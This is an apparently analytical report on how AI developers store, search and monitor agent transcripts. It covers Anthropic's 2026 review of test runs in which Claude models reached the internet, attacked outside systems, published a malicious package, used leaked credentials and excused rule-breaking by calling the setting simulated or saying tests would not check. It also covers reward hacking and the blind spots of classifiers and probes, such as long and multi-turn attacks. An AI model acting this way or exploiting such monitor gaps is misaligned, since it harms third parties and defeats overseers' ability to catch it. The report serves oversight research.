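- A company that lets another firm hold its data may have to notify all its own customers, change its contracts with them and meet internal rules on storage and auditing.
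- Some companies may not let outsiders see certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, so they wanted their own trained staff to review anything a monitor flagged.
- They weren't sure that Anthropic's automated monitoring would meet their regulators' standards.

Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it announced alongside Fable 5.1 and designed with more than 100 customers, including large US banks. With EFS, the customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or use of stolen credentials. They send any flags to the customer, whose staff decide what to do, and no Anthropic employee has to read the text.

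Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a company can choose only the ones it needs. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers that store the data themselves pay their cloud provider to store it, read and write it, and move it out. These charges should be small for text. A bank spending $160,000 a day on 10,000 of the 200-turn agent runs would have 480 gigabytes of data in a 30-day window. Storing this would cost about $11 a month, and moving all of it out of the cloud once would cost about $43, assuming a rate of $0.09 per gigabyte.

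EFS has an advantage besides privacy. A bank's security team can probably tell more easily than Anthropic whether an odd request came from an intruder or from an engineer doing a strange but legitimate job.

But sending flags to the customer is less useful when the customer, or the person who receives its flags, is the one misusing the model. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain what happens if a customer ignores a serious flag. Splitting the records among many companies' clouds may also make it harder to link an attacker's activity across accounts at several companies. Anthropic might need each customer's cooperation to search old transcripts for a kind of incident nobody had thought to look for at the time. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that customers store the data under their own retention policies, so some of it may already be gone.

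OpenAI is testing a different arrangement called Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the system scans related interactions for patterns of misuse while preserving zero data retention, and sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. The developer sees less, but a reviewer can't easily tell whether a signal is a false alarm without the text behind it.

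In late November 2026, EFS was still unavailable. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that 30-day retention remains the default and that eligible customers can use the model with zero retention in the meantime. Anthropic limits this temporary option to customers' own internal business applications. For these customers, monitoring across requests will begin only when they adopt EFS.

### Legal duties to keep logs

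The European Union's AI Act requires some organisations to keep logs, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for certain uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and safety components of products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A coding agent isn't high-risk merely because it is powerful, so these rules wouldn't cover most of the transcripts discussed so far.

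The Act divides duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer uses it. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* gives the text of the record-keeping rule. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the provider's duty to keep logs, and the European Commission's *Article 26* gives the deployer's duties.

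| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor the system's operation and report serious incidents |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Other laws can change the six-month minimum, and both articles specifically mention data protection law. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

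None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

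The same amendment lets the EU's AI Office order operators it supervises to retain any data the Office needs to assess whether they are complying.

The six-month rule could apply to a company whose model provider deletes everything after 30 days, or keeps nothing. A bank that used Claude to score loan applications would have to keep the logs it controlled, whatever Anthropic did with its copy. Those logs might contain much less than a transcript. Article 12 requires logging of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, and doesn't mention reasoning or tool results. It sets a detailed minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Logs from those systems must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

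### Keeping logs and reading them

A company could comply with Articles 12 and 19 without anyone opening a log. Article 26(5) comes closer to requiring someone to read the logs, because it requires deployers to monitor the system, and Article 12 lists this monitoring as one purpose of the logs. But deployers monitor according to the provider's instructions, and Article 26 doesn't specify how much of the log anyone must examine or how soon.

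Storing transcripts also costs far less than reviewing them. For the developer with 100,000 long runs a day, storing six months of text would cost about $8,000 a year, roughly a hundredth of what it would cost to have even Luna read every transcript once.

Some companies may struggle to use the logs they keep. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover the relevant AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

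AI developers have also kept records without reading them in time. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler compared an OpenAI agent's escape from its test environment with the intrusions that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026. The firm found that in both cases the company responsible held the main evidence but examined it only after an unrelated event. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed the escape on 21 July, and notified the affected organisations within days.

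## Searching old transcripts after an incident

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 stored test runs and found three incidents within a day. The review missed another incident, and by September the company had widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

### The July review

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed an escape in which several of its models got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data sets. On Thursday 23 July, Anthropic began checking whether any of its own models had reached the internet during hacking tests, which it had run since February 2025. The same day, staff found transcripts in which Claude might have done so, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By Friday, staff had identified all three incidents. On Monday, Anthropic notified the affected organisations and Irregular, the partner that built the test environments.

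Anthropic had picked out the 141,006 runs because it believed Claude could have obtained internet access in them. At the length and reading speed assumed earlier for AISI's transcripts, one person working full-time would need about 47 years to read them. Anthropic instead used an agentic search, in which a model looks through the collection with search tools and chooses which transcripts to open. This is fast because the model skips most of the text, but it is hard to tell afterwards how much of the collection it covered.

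### The transcripts it missed

In August, Anthropic staff were assembling transcripts for an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They came across another set of runs with internet access, which the July search had missed. They scanned the set and found a fourth incident, from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed it on 9 September.

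The July search therefore found three of the four incidents now known, and six of the seven runs involved. Anthropic's account suggests that the seventh run was not among the 141,006. If so, the search missed it because of incomplete coverage, and a better reader would have missed it too.

A week before the disclosure, Rep. Casar's office had complained that Anthropic still hadn't explained which period, models and kinds of tests the 141,006 runs covered. Those details might have helped an outsider spot the gap.

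The January transcript was about seven months old by August. Anthropic could find it only because it had kept its own test records for much longer than the 30 days that apply to customer data.

### The four incidents

All four runs took place in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, in which a model has to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. Each run took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

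| Model | Runs | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Made its own target unreachable, then took over a third party's machine and read one person's personal information | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name and copied its users' data | In the most aggressive run, the company's system stopped responding |
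| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used a security company's leaked credentials to enter its database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | 1 | Lost its target when the machine shut down, then attacked neighbouring systems and got into one | It recognised a real company and stopped |

In the January run, the Opus 4.6 version found that it couldn't reach its target and tried to abandon the task, but a second configuration mistake had broken the command for doing so. It tried to give up seven more times. Anyone reading the transcript at the time would probably have noticed that something was wrong with the test, even without knowing about the internet connection.

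### The wider search

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic ran a search that it described as intentionally broad. The 481 million transcripts included all those from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as training runs, subagents' logs, and many tests unrelated to hacking.

The search first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet), and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and identified the four known incidents again. Anthropic reports no other case "of similar or worse severity".

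The first stage was probably an ordinary text search. Web addresses have a fixed format, so a program can find them by pattern matching alone. But they are also common in program files and error messages, so a search for any web address would surely have flagged far more than one transcript in fifty. The criteria were presumably narrower, and Anthropic hasn't published them.

Finding the four known incidents again is reassuring, but it is a weak test of recall. A search that caught only half of all such incidents would still catch all four one time in sixteen. The people who designed this search also already knew what the four looked like. A stronger test would be to hide invented incidents in the collection without telling the designers and count how many the search finds.

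The second stage could also have missed relevant runs. Claude had to pick out seven runs from 9.2 million, about one in 1.3 million, and a model reviewing transcripts can too readily accept the claims in them. When Anthropic later tried one of its offline monitors on the Mythos 5 run, the monitor classified the activity as allowed because the model had claimed to be in a simulation.

Anthropic's wording could also cover milder cases. The company hasn't reported how many it found, how many transcripts Claude passed on to human reviewers, or how many of those the reviewers read.

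#### METR's investigation

METR may be able to answer some of these questions. Its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. The initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. By early December 2026, METR did not appear to have published a report on the four incidents.

METR has published two other reviews of Anthropic since September, but neither examines this search. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's own report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is about how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for that assessment, so a published report on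 the incidents might also leave out a lot.

### What the wider search probably cost

Anthropic hasn't published how long the transcripts are, so any estimate depends on an assumed average length, and the table uses three. The lower price, $0.50 per million input tokens, is the batch price of a fairly cheap model such as GPT-6.1 Terra. The higher price, $4, is the batch price of Claude Fable 5.2.

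| Assumed average length | All 481 million at $0.50 | All 481 million at $4 | Flagged 9.2 million at $0.50 | Flagged 9.2 million at $4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | $2.4 million | $19 million | $0.05 million | $0.4 million |
| 50,000 tokens | $12 million | $96 million | $0.23 million | $1.8 million |
| 200,000 tokens | $48 million | $385 million | $0.9 million | $7.4 million |

The flagged transcripts average 50,000 tokens each, for a total of about 460 billion. Reading only these transcripts saves about $12 million with the cheaper model and $94 million with the more expensive one. Having Fable 5.2 write a 500-token verdict on each would add about $92,000.

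The first stage costs very little by comparison. On the same assumption, a program scanning one gigabyte per second could search the whole collection in 27 hours on a single machine.

The true saving is probably smaller, because longer transcripts are more likely to contain a web address, so the flagged transcripts were probably longer than average. The runs in the four incidents were long. At one point the internal research model used roughly 50,000 tokens reasoning about whether the internet it had reached was real. If flagged transcripts averaged 250,000 tokens while the whole collection still averaged 50,000, reading them would cost between $1.2 million and $9.2 million, and the first stage would cut the cost by a factor of 10 instead of 52.

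The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says that almost no other developer could run a search on this scale, and describes Anthropic's report as an account of "how expensive knowing is". Few developers have 481 million transcripts to search, but smaller collections cost less to search. Under the middle assumption and at the higher price, the two stages cost less than half a cent per stored transcript, so a company with a million transcripts could run the same search for about $4,000.

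The staff time that followed probably cost more. Anthropic's researchers analysed three of the incidents in depth, with experiments on the transcripts and on the models' internal activations. They hadn't yet examined the fourth as closely when they published.

### The contractors' conversations

Anthropic's other large search in 2026 was for misuse by people. Like many developers, Anthropic pays contractors to talk to its models and judge the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that should have blocked help with biological weapons did not run on any of these conversations, because of the setting described earlier.

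The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of the people could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic admits that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

Anthropic had no recorded flags to review, but it still had the conversations. It ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message a person had sent in the period, with instructions to flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and staff sorted them by origin.

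| Origin | Flagged | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same platforms | 757 | None reported |
| Red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful answers on purpose | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |

Staff read 92 transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful covered material with both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

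This search could not start with a cheap keyword filter, because people can ask about dangerous biology in many different words, and searching for disease names would also flag ordinary medical questions. A language model had to check all 133 million exchanges, and Anthropic kept the cost down by giving it only the human messages. Assuming 200 tokens per message and 300 tokens of instructions each time, the input would cost about $67,000 at the batch price of Claude Sonnet 5.5. Including the models' replies, at an assumed 500 tokens each, would have doubled that.

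A search that leaves out the AI's replies can miss dangerous answers to questions that sound harmless. With costs this low, the replies seem worth reading too.

The sorting is another weak point, because real misuse would be hardest to recognise in red-teaming, where a tester's job can explain almost any request. Staff read 8% of the 378 red-teaming transcripts, so if one had been a real attempt to get help with a weapon, they would most likely have missed it.

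Red-team testers know when they have asked for something dangerous, so Anthropic could also have used their transcripts to check what share of those conversations Sonnet 5 flagged. The Next Web's account doesn't give that share. Without it, 1,197 flags from 133 million exchanges might mean that there was very little to find, or that the model missed a lot.

The review still led Anthropic to correct an earlier safety claim. Its first Risk Report, in February, had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed at that time from very low to low. It also believes the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

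### New questions for old transcripts

Stored transcripts can be searched years later for behavior that monitors weren't instructed to look for at the time. Until the summer of 2026, for example, Anthropic hadn't closely tracked what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that it should stop. After seeing it in the Mythos 5 transcript, researchers used AI models to look for it in the training records of five models.

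The readers flagged 1.7% to 4.1% of training episodes, depending on the model and training stage. These cases were much milder than the incident. In the most common kind, Mythos 5 argued that it could break a rule because the automated tests wouldn't check. Researchers also looked specifically for reckless or dishonest acts that a model had excused because its surroundings were simulated. They found these in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, mostly in a group of computer-use tasks, some of which couldn't be solved because the setup was flawed.

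This did not explain the incident. Neither behaviour became more common during Mythos 5's training, so training did not obviously reward either, and Anthropic found no single root cause. The percentages are uncertain because they depend on the judgement of the models that read the transcripts, and researchers couldn't check every verdict by hand.

A full transcript also lets researchers restart a model from any point in a run. In July, Anthropic credited its internal research model with stopping after it identified its target as real. Researchers later restarted the model from that point many times and let it take up to ten more actions. It stopped in only 5.5% of these attempts, so the original stop now looks lucky, though Anthropic doesn't know whether the model would have stopped later in the others.

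Anthropic also changed its mind about the incidents as a whole. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September it regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. The transcripts were the same, but researchers had studied them for six more weeks. The day after publishing, Anthropic still had to correct two details, including how many neighbouring systems the research model had entered.

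### Too late for the first victim

The malicious package that Mythos 5 published was online for less than an hour before the registry's security system removed it, and 15 systems installed it in that time. A transcript search the next morning would have been too late to protect them, and Anthropic ran its search long after that.

Searching transcripts soon after an incident can still prevent the next one. In January, the Opus 4.6 version got out of its test environment by the same route that the internal research model used in June. If someone had read the January transcript that month and closed the route, the June intrusion would probably not have happened. Anthropic accepts that it and Irregular could both have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

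But nobody had a reason to look. Another company's disclosure prompted the July review, and the August discovery came from preparing files for METR. Separately, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had obtained unauthorised access to its models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. Anthropic has argued that its monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour by its models. thezvi criticises that argument, pointing to the incidents that went unnoticed until July and asking, "So, are you sure you would notice?" The question is fair, but he overstates the case by treating all 141,006 runs as having had open internet access, when Anthropic said only that access was possible.

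Laws on incident reporting don't solve this problem, because they require a company to report an incident only once it knows about it. A developer that never searches its transcripts may not learn of incidents it would otherwise have to report.

### Incidents outside the search

A search that filters transcripts in a first stage can find only incidents that leave the signs the filter looks for. The shop's agent in the earlier example borrowed an administrator's password and used it on the shop's own database. If its transcript contained no public address, a search for signs of internet access would discard it and Claude would never read it. The same is true for an agent that deleted a colleague's files or faked experimental results. Anthropic's result is good evidence about models that reached the internet, but it provides almost no evidence about harm inside a closed network.

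A developer also can't search transcripts it doesn't have. AISI discovered its own incident in July. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs with it. Anthropic's September report leaves those runs out, and the company assessed them in October.

Finally, a stored transcript may not be genuine. METR investigated OpenAI's incident in August, and noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts it examined were fake. Network logs can provide a check because they record the traffic itself rather than an agent's account of it. Casar's office asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected such logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reading them. Anthropic had not answered as of the letter of 2 September.

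## Classifiers cheap enough to run on all traffic

Anthropic could afford to search 481 million transcripts because a cheap filter discarded 98% of them before a language model read any. Developers also run cheap filters continuously on everything their models read and write. The table lists four kinds of filter, with a mid-sized main model for comparison.

| Method | Input | Operations per token | Output |
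|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | Text | A handful | The matching passage |
| Small text encoder (14 million parameters) | Text | 28 million | One score per transcript |
| Fine-tuned small model (4 billion) | Text | 8 billion | A score that changes as the text grows |
| Probe | The main model's activations | 0.4 million | A score at every token |
| Main model (27 billion) | Text | 54 billion | The next token |

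The counts for the three models use the approximation in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) of two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. The first three methods read text, and larger models need more computation to do so. A probe needs far less computation than even the small encoder, but only someone with access to the main model's internals can run one.

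### Fixed patterns

A program that searches for fixed patterns, such as IP addresses or the command for deleting a file, needs no training data and runs on an ordinary processor. But it misses other wordings and can't distinguish harmful matches from harmless ones. When Anthropic's unlogged subagent deleted other people's jobs on a cluster, a search for the delete command would have found a match if the subagent's actions had been logged, but it would also have matched every time an agent deleted its own job.

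Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) ran into the same problem while preparing the data for *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*. Some of their transcripts came from agents with instructions to cheat, and they wanted to drop any in which the agent mentioned those instructions. Phrases such as "red team" were easy to search for, but an agent that writes about getting round a test may be referring to its instructions or just describing its plan. They added a language model to distinguish the two, and it flagged 1,246 of the 3,632 transcripts in which agents had cheated.

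### Small text encoders

An encoder turns a text into a short list of numbers, and a simple formula turns those numbers into a score. In 15 hours on a laptop, Belenky and colleagues trained an encoder with 14 million parameters to recognise reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit for a task without really doing it, for example by faking the output an automated test looks for. They compared it with GPT-5.4 prompted to judge the same kind of transcript.

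The main measure was AUC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen real case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The encoder reached 0.947 and the language model 0.951.

These two figures come from different sets of transcripts. The encoder's set had 248 extra harmless transcripts from agents that had instructions to cheat, and these transcripts are harder to tell from real cheating. On the 442 transcripts that both monitors scored, the encoder's AUC was 0.965. With each monitor's threshold set to flag 5% of the harmless transcripts, the encoder caught 91% of the cheating and the language model caught 71%.

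Belenky and colleagues roughly estimate that the encoder costs a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model, with a range from a thousandth to a hundred-thousandth. The estimate compares OpenAI's list price, about one cent per transcript, with the cost of the electricity used by a laptop. Language models have also become cheaper. GPT-6 Luna could read a 10,000-token transcript in batch mode for about a twentieth of a cent, some 500 times the cost of the encoder's electricity, though a cheaper model may also judge transcripts less accurately.

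The encoder has other limits:

- It reads at most 4,096 tokens, about 1% of the 200-turn transcript used as an example earlier.
- It relies heavily on the agent's written reasoning. Without that text its AUC fell to 0.62. A second encoder, trained only on task descriptions, commands and their results, reached 0.76 and caught 23% of the cheating at a 5% false positive rate. A customer whose copy of a transcript lacks the chain of thought would be in this position.
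- The data came from only three agent models.

The same data set shows how easily a classifier can learn the wrong thing. The instruction to cheat was still visible in the original transcripts, so a program that only counted the words in the first two actions could recognise it and reached an AUC of about 0.97. Belenky and colleagues left those transcripts out, but a less careful developer could have published that score.

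### Fine-tuned small models

A developer can also fine-tune a small language model on labelled examples to detect harmful conversations. Such a model captures much more of a conversation's meaning than an encoder does, but it has to process every token. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, compares four sizes of classifier at Anthropic, with illustrative costs of 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% of the main model's.

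Anthropic's first production design was relatively expensive. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a model generate training examples from it. One classifier checked what users asked and another checked what the model answered. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), this added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the design cut the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's safety training) from 86% to 4.4%.

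The design evaluated answers without the questions, so it could miss an answer that looks harmless alone but is dangerous as a reply to a particular request. Anthropic replaced the pair with a single classifier that takes in both sides of the exchange, then spent two more rounds of work making it affordable.

| System | Compute (first design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attack attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
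|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Very small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a small classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

In the last system, a probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the small classifier. Anthropic puts the total overhead at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4. That fits the table, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%.

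The saving in compute is large and well supported, but the other improvements are less certain. Anthropic says refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% in early 2025 to 0.05%. But when Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured their own version of the first design, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. By that measure, the fall was closer to a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the one before it.

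Testers found one serious weakness in the final system in about 198,000 attack attempts. At the first design's rate, they would have expected to find about four, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

A 1% overhead on the $16 agent run in the earlier example would be about 16 cents. GPT-6 Luna could read the finished transcript in batch for two cents, so a classifier system is no longer necessarily the cheapest way to check every transcript. However, a classifier system checks the output while the model is still writing, and using Luna to check every action live would cost about 46 cents for the whole run.

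### Why a probe costs almost nothing

For each token, every layer of a language model computes thousands of activations. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights, *b* a constant, and σ the function that maps the sum to a number between 0 and 1.

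Cunningham, Wei and colleagues work through an example of a probe that reads 4,096 activations from each of 46 layers, or 188,416 in total. With one multiplication and one addition per activation, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 21,000 times as many. The main model has 27 billion parameters and needs 54 billion operations per token, so the probe adds less than 0.001% to its computation. The probe can be this small because the main model has already done the heavy computation needed to interpret the text.

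Probes are somewhat less accurate than good text classifiers. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) tested both on answers from the same 32-billion-parameter model. Qwen3Guard, a text classifier with 4 billion parameters, had an AUC of 0.996, and the best probe had 0.982. Qwen3Guard needed about 760,000 times as much extra computation as another probe, which averages its scores over a moving stretch of text. When the monitors scored answers as the model wrote them, that probe caught 91% of the harmful answers and flagged 1.7% of the safe ones, compared with 95% and 5.8% for Qwen3Guard.

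### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind uses probes in its public Gemini products to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares several probe designs with prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge the same requests. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. The table gives error rates for Flash and four probes.

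| Error | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Averaging probe | Attention probe | Attention probe trained on long prompts | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.3% | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 14.1% | 11.4% | 10.1% | 7.0% | 6.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 13.7% | 10.0% | 9.4% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 6.1% | 99.1% | 87.9% | 1.3% | 3.0% |
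| Attacks over several turns missed | 13.5% | 63.3% | 35.9% | 29.3% | 26.3% |

The averaging probe fails on long prompts because it takes the mean of its scores over all tokens. A 500-token harmful request in a 900,000-token prompt makes up only 0.06% of that mean. An attention probe learns which tokens to give more weight, but it also failed on long prompts when trained only on short examples.

Training on long prompts solved the problem at 22 times the training cost. The selected probe solved most of it more cheaply. It averages scores over ten-token windows and uses the highest average, so harmless text elsewhere can't dilute a harmful passage. Taking the maximum can cause false alarms, because a longer text is more likely to contain a stray high score. One of the other designs flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

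No probe in the table came close to Flash on attacks that take several turns. This may be partly because the training data had 1,928 short attacks and only 41 that took several turns.

These tests covered only what users typed. Kramár and colleagues did not test whether a probe can recognise harm partway through a model's own work, as monitoring an agent requires.

### What customers lose without access

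Activations exist only on the machines that run the model. A customer of Anthropic or OpenAI receives text, so only the provider can attach a probe to Claude or GPT-6. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware has access to the activations and can attach its own probes.

A customer could instead feed a closed model's transcripts to an open-weight model and run a probe on that model. Guan and colleagues did something similar when they used a probe on their 32-billion-parameter model to score smaller models' answers. Blocking the answers the probe flagged cut the success rate of attacks on one small model from 50% to 4%. But the larger model has to process every token, which takes about eight times as much computation as Qwen3Guard, a small text classifier that was also more accurate. A customer would do better to run the classifier.

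Monitors may gain little from using a model's original activations instead of activations from rereading the conversation. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to predict whether a hint or a planted instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors used activations from the original run, while others used activations from the same model rereading the conversation in a different format or with an added instruction. The original activations improved AUC by at most 0.014 over the best alternative. This suggests that customers without access to the original activations mainly lose the low price of monitoring with them. However, the same model did the rereading, so the result doesn't settle what customers would lose by using a different one.

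### High AUC, few detections

AUC measures how well a monitor ranks transcripts across all possible thresholds, but a developer can use only thresholds that produce few false alarms. For example, if every real incident scores higher than 92% of harmless transcripts and lower than the other 8%, the monitor has a high AUC of 0.92. But if the developer can tolerate flagging only 5% of harmless transcripts, the monitor catches none of the incidents.

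*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested a probe that predicted whether an agent that had just read a planted malicious instruction would carry it out. The probe had an AUC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instruction in at least one of ten attempts. Gao considers this result tentative because the test had fewer than the 40 such cases set beforehand as a minimum. On two larger tests, monitors that combined activations with text had AUCs of 0.96 and 0.94 and detected 64% and 72% of cases with the same false-alarm target.

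A threshold can also give a different false alarm rate than intended, because developers choose it using sample data and real traffic differs from the sample. In Gao's test, thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave almost 19% and 20%. Guan and colleagues aimed for 1% with their most accurate probe and got 3.9%.

False alarms add up over an agent's run. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, it will flag 40% of harmless ten-step runs and practically every harmless run of 200 steps. To keep false alarms to 1% of 200-step runs, it could wrongly flag only about one step in 20,000. Errors within one run probably aren't independent, which makes the real figures less extreme, but little can be inferred about the false positive rate per run from the rate per step alone.

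Gao also gives a minimum amount of test data. If the true false positive rate were α, the chance of seeing no false alarm in *m* independent harmless cases would be (1 − α)^*m*. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, a developer needs at least 59 harmless cases, and for 0.1% about 3,000. Anyone with a large archive can find that many, but the cases have to resemble the traffic the monitor will later run on.

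Most published results are for false positive rates of 1% to 5%, which are far too high for rare incidents. In Anthropic's July review, about one run in 23,500 contained an intrusion. A monitor with the encoder's 91% recall and 5% false positive rate would raise about 1,300 false alarms for each intrusion it found. With a false positive rate of 0.05%, the share of traffic that Anthropic's latest classifiers refuse, it would raise about 13.

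### Harms that nobody has labelled

Biological weapons are a good subject for a classifier because experts can write down what is forbidden, a model can generate thousands of examples, and the instructions are dangerous no matter who asks for them. For harms like this, running a classifier on all traffic is worth 1% of the compute.

Many agent incidents are harder to recognise from the type of action alone. The shop's agent logged in to a database with a password, as agents routinely do, and no single step shows that it lacked permission. In the hacking exercises that went wrong, the agents had been told to break into a computer, so a classifier trained to recognise hacking would have flagged nearly every run, including the thousands that stayed inside the test environment.

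Collecting training data also costs money. *Doomed from the Start* (2026), which uses probes to stop agent runs that are likely to fail, calculates how many runs it takes to recover that cost by dividing it by the net saving per run. The same calculation applies to a safety classifier that replaces a model reader. If collecting and labelling the data cost $50,000 (an assumption) and the classifier cost almost nothing to run, it would pay for itself after about 29,000 of the 200-turn transcripts if it replaced Claude Fable 5.2, and after 2.5 million if it replaced GPT-6 Luna. A developer with 100,000 runs a day would recover the cost within a day if replacing Fable and within a month if replacing Luna. A small company replacing Luna might never recover it. A probe's weights also fit only the model it was trained on, so the developer has to retrain or at least recheck the probe with every new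 release.

There is some evidence that these failures can be fixed. Testers found serious weaknesses in Anthropic's system about half as often when it read questions and answers together. Training on long examples cut the share of long attacks that Google's attention probe missed from 88% to 1.3%. Developers can often close a gap within months of learning about it.

But someone has to find the gap first. Anthropic began to track biased reasoning closely only after it appeared in an incident. Known cases can also be scarce. Anthropic's seven intrusion runs are too few to train a classifier, so a developer would have to generate artificial examples, which may resemble one another more than they resemble the next real incident.

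Pairing a classifier with a slower reader helps when the classifier's score is inconclusive. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash decide the roughly 8% of requests for which their probe's score was least conclusive. The combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the margins of error were wide. But an unfamiliar kind of incident may get a low score and never reach the slower reader, so a developer that wants to find new kinds of incident also needs a reader for transcripts that the classifier scored low.

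## Language models as readers, arranged in stages

Unlike most classifiers, a general language model can often detect that the shop's agent had no permission to use the administrator's password, because it can compare the manager's request with how the agent got the password. But having a top model read a long transcript costs a dollar or more, so developers usually use cheaper monitors to select which transcripts it reads.

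### What a model reader gets and gives back

A model reader's prompt contains instructions on what to look for, the user's original request, and all or part of the transcript. The model needs the request because deleting a folder may be what one user wanted but cause serious harm to another. *Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Against Covert Misalignment* (2026) uses prompts of this kind to get a suspicion score that covers everything the agent has done so far.

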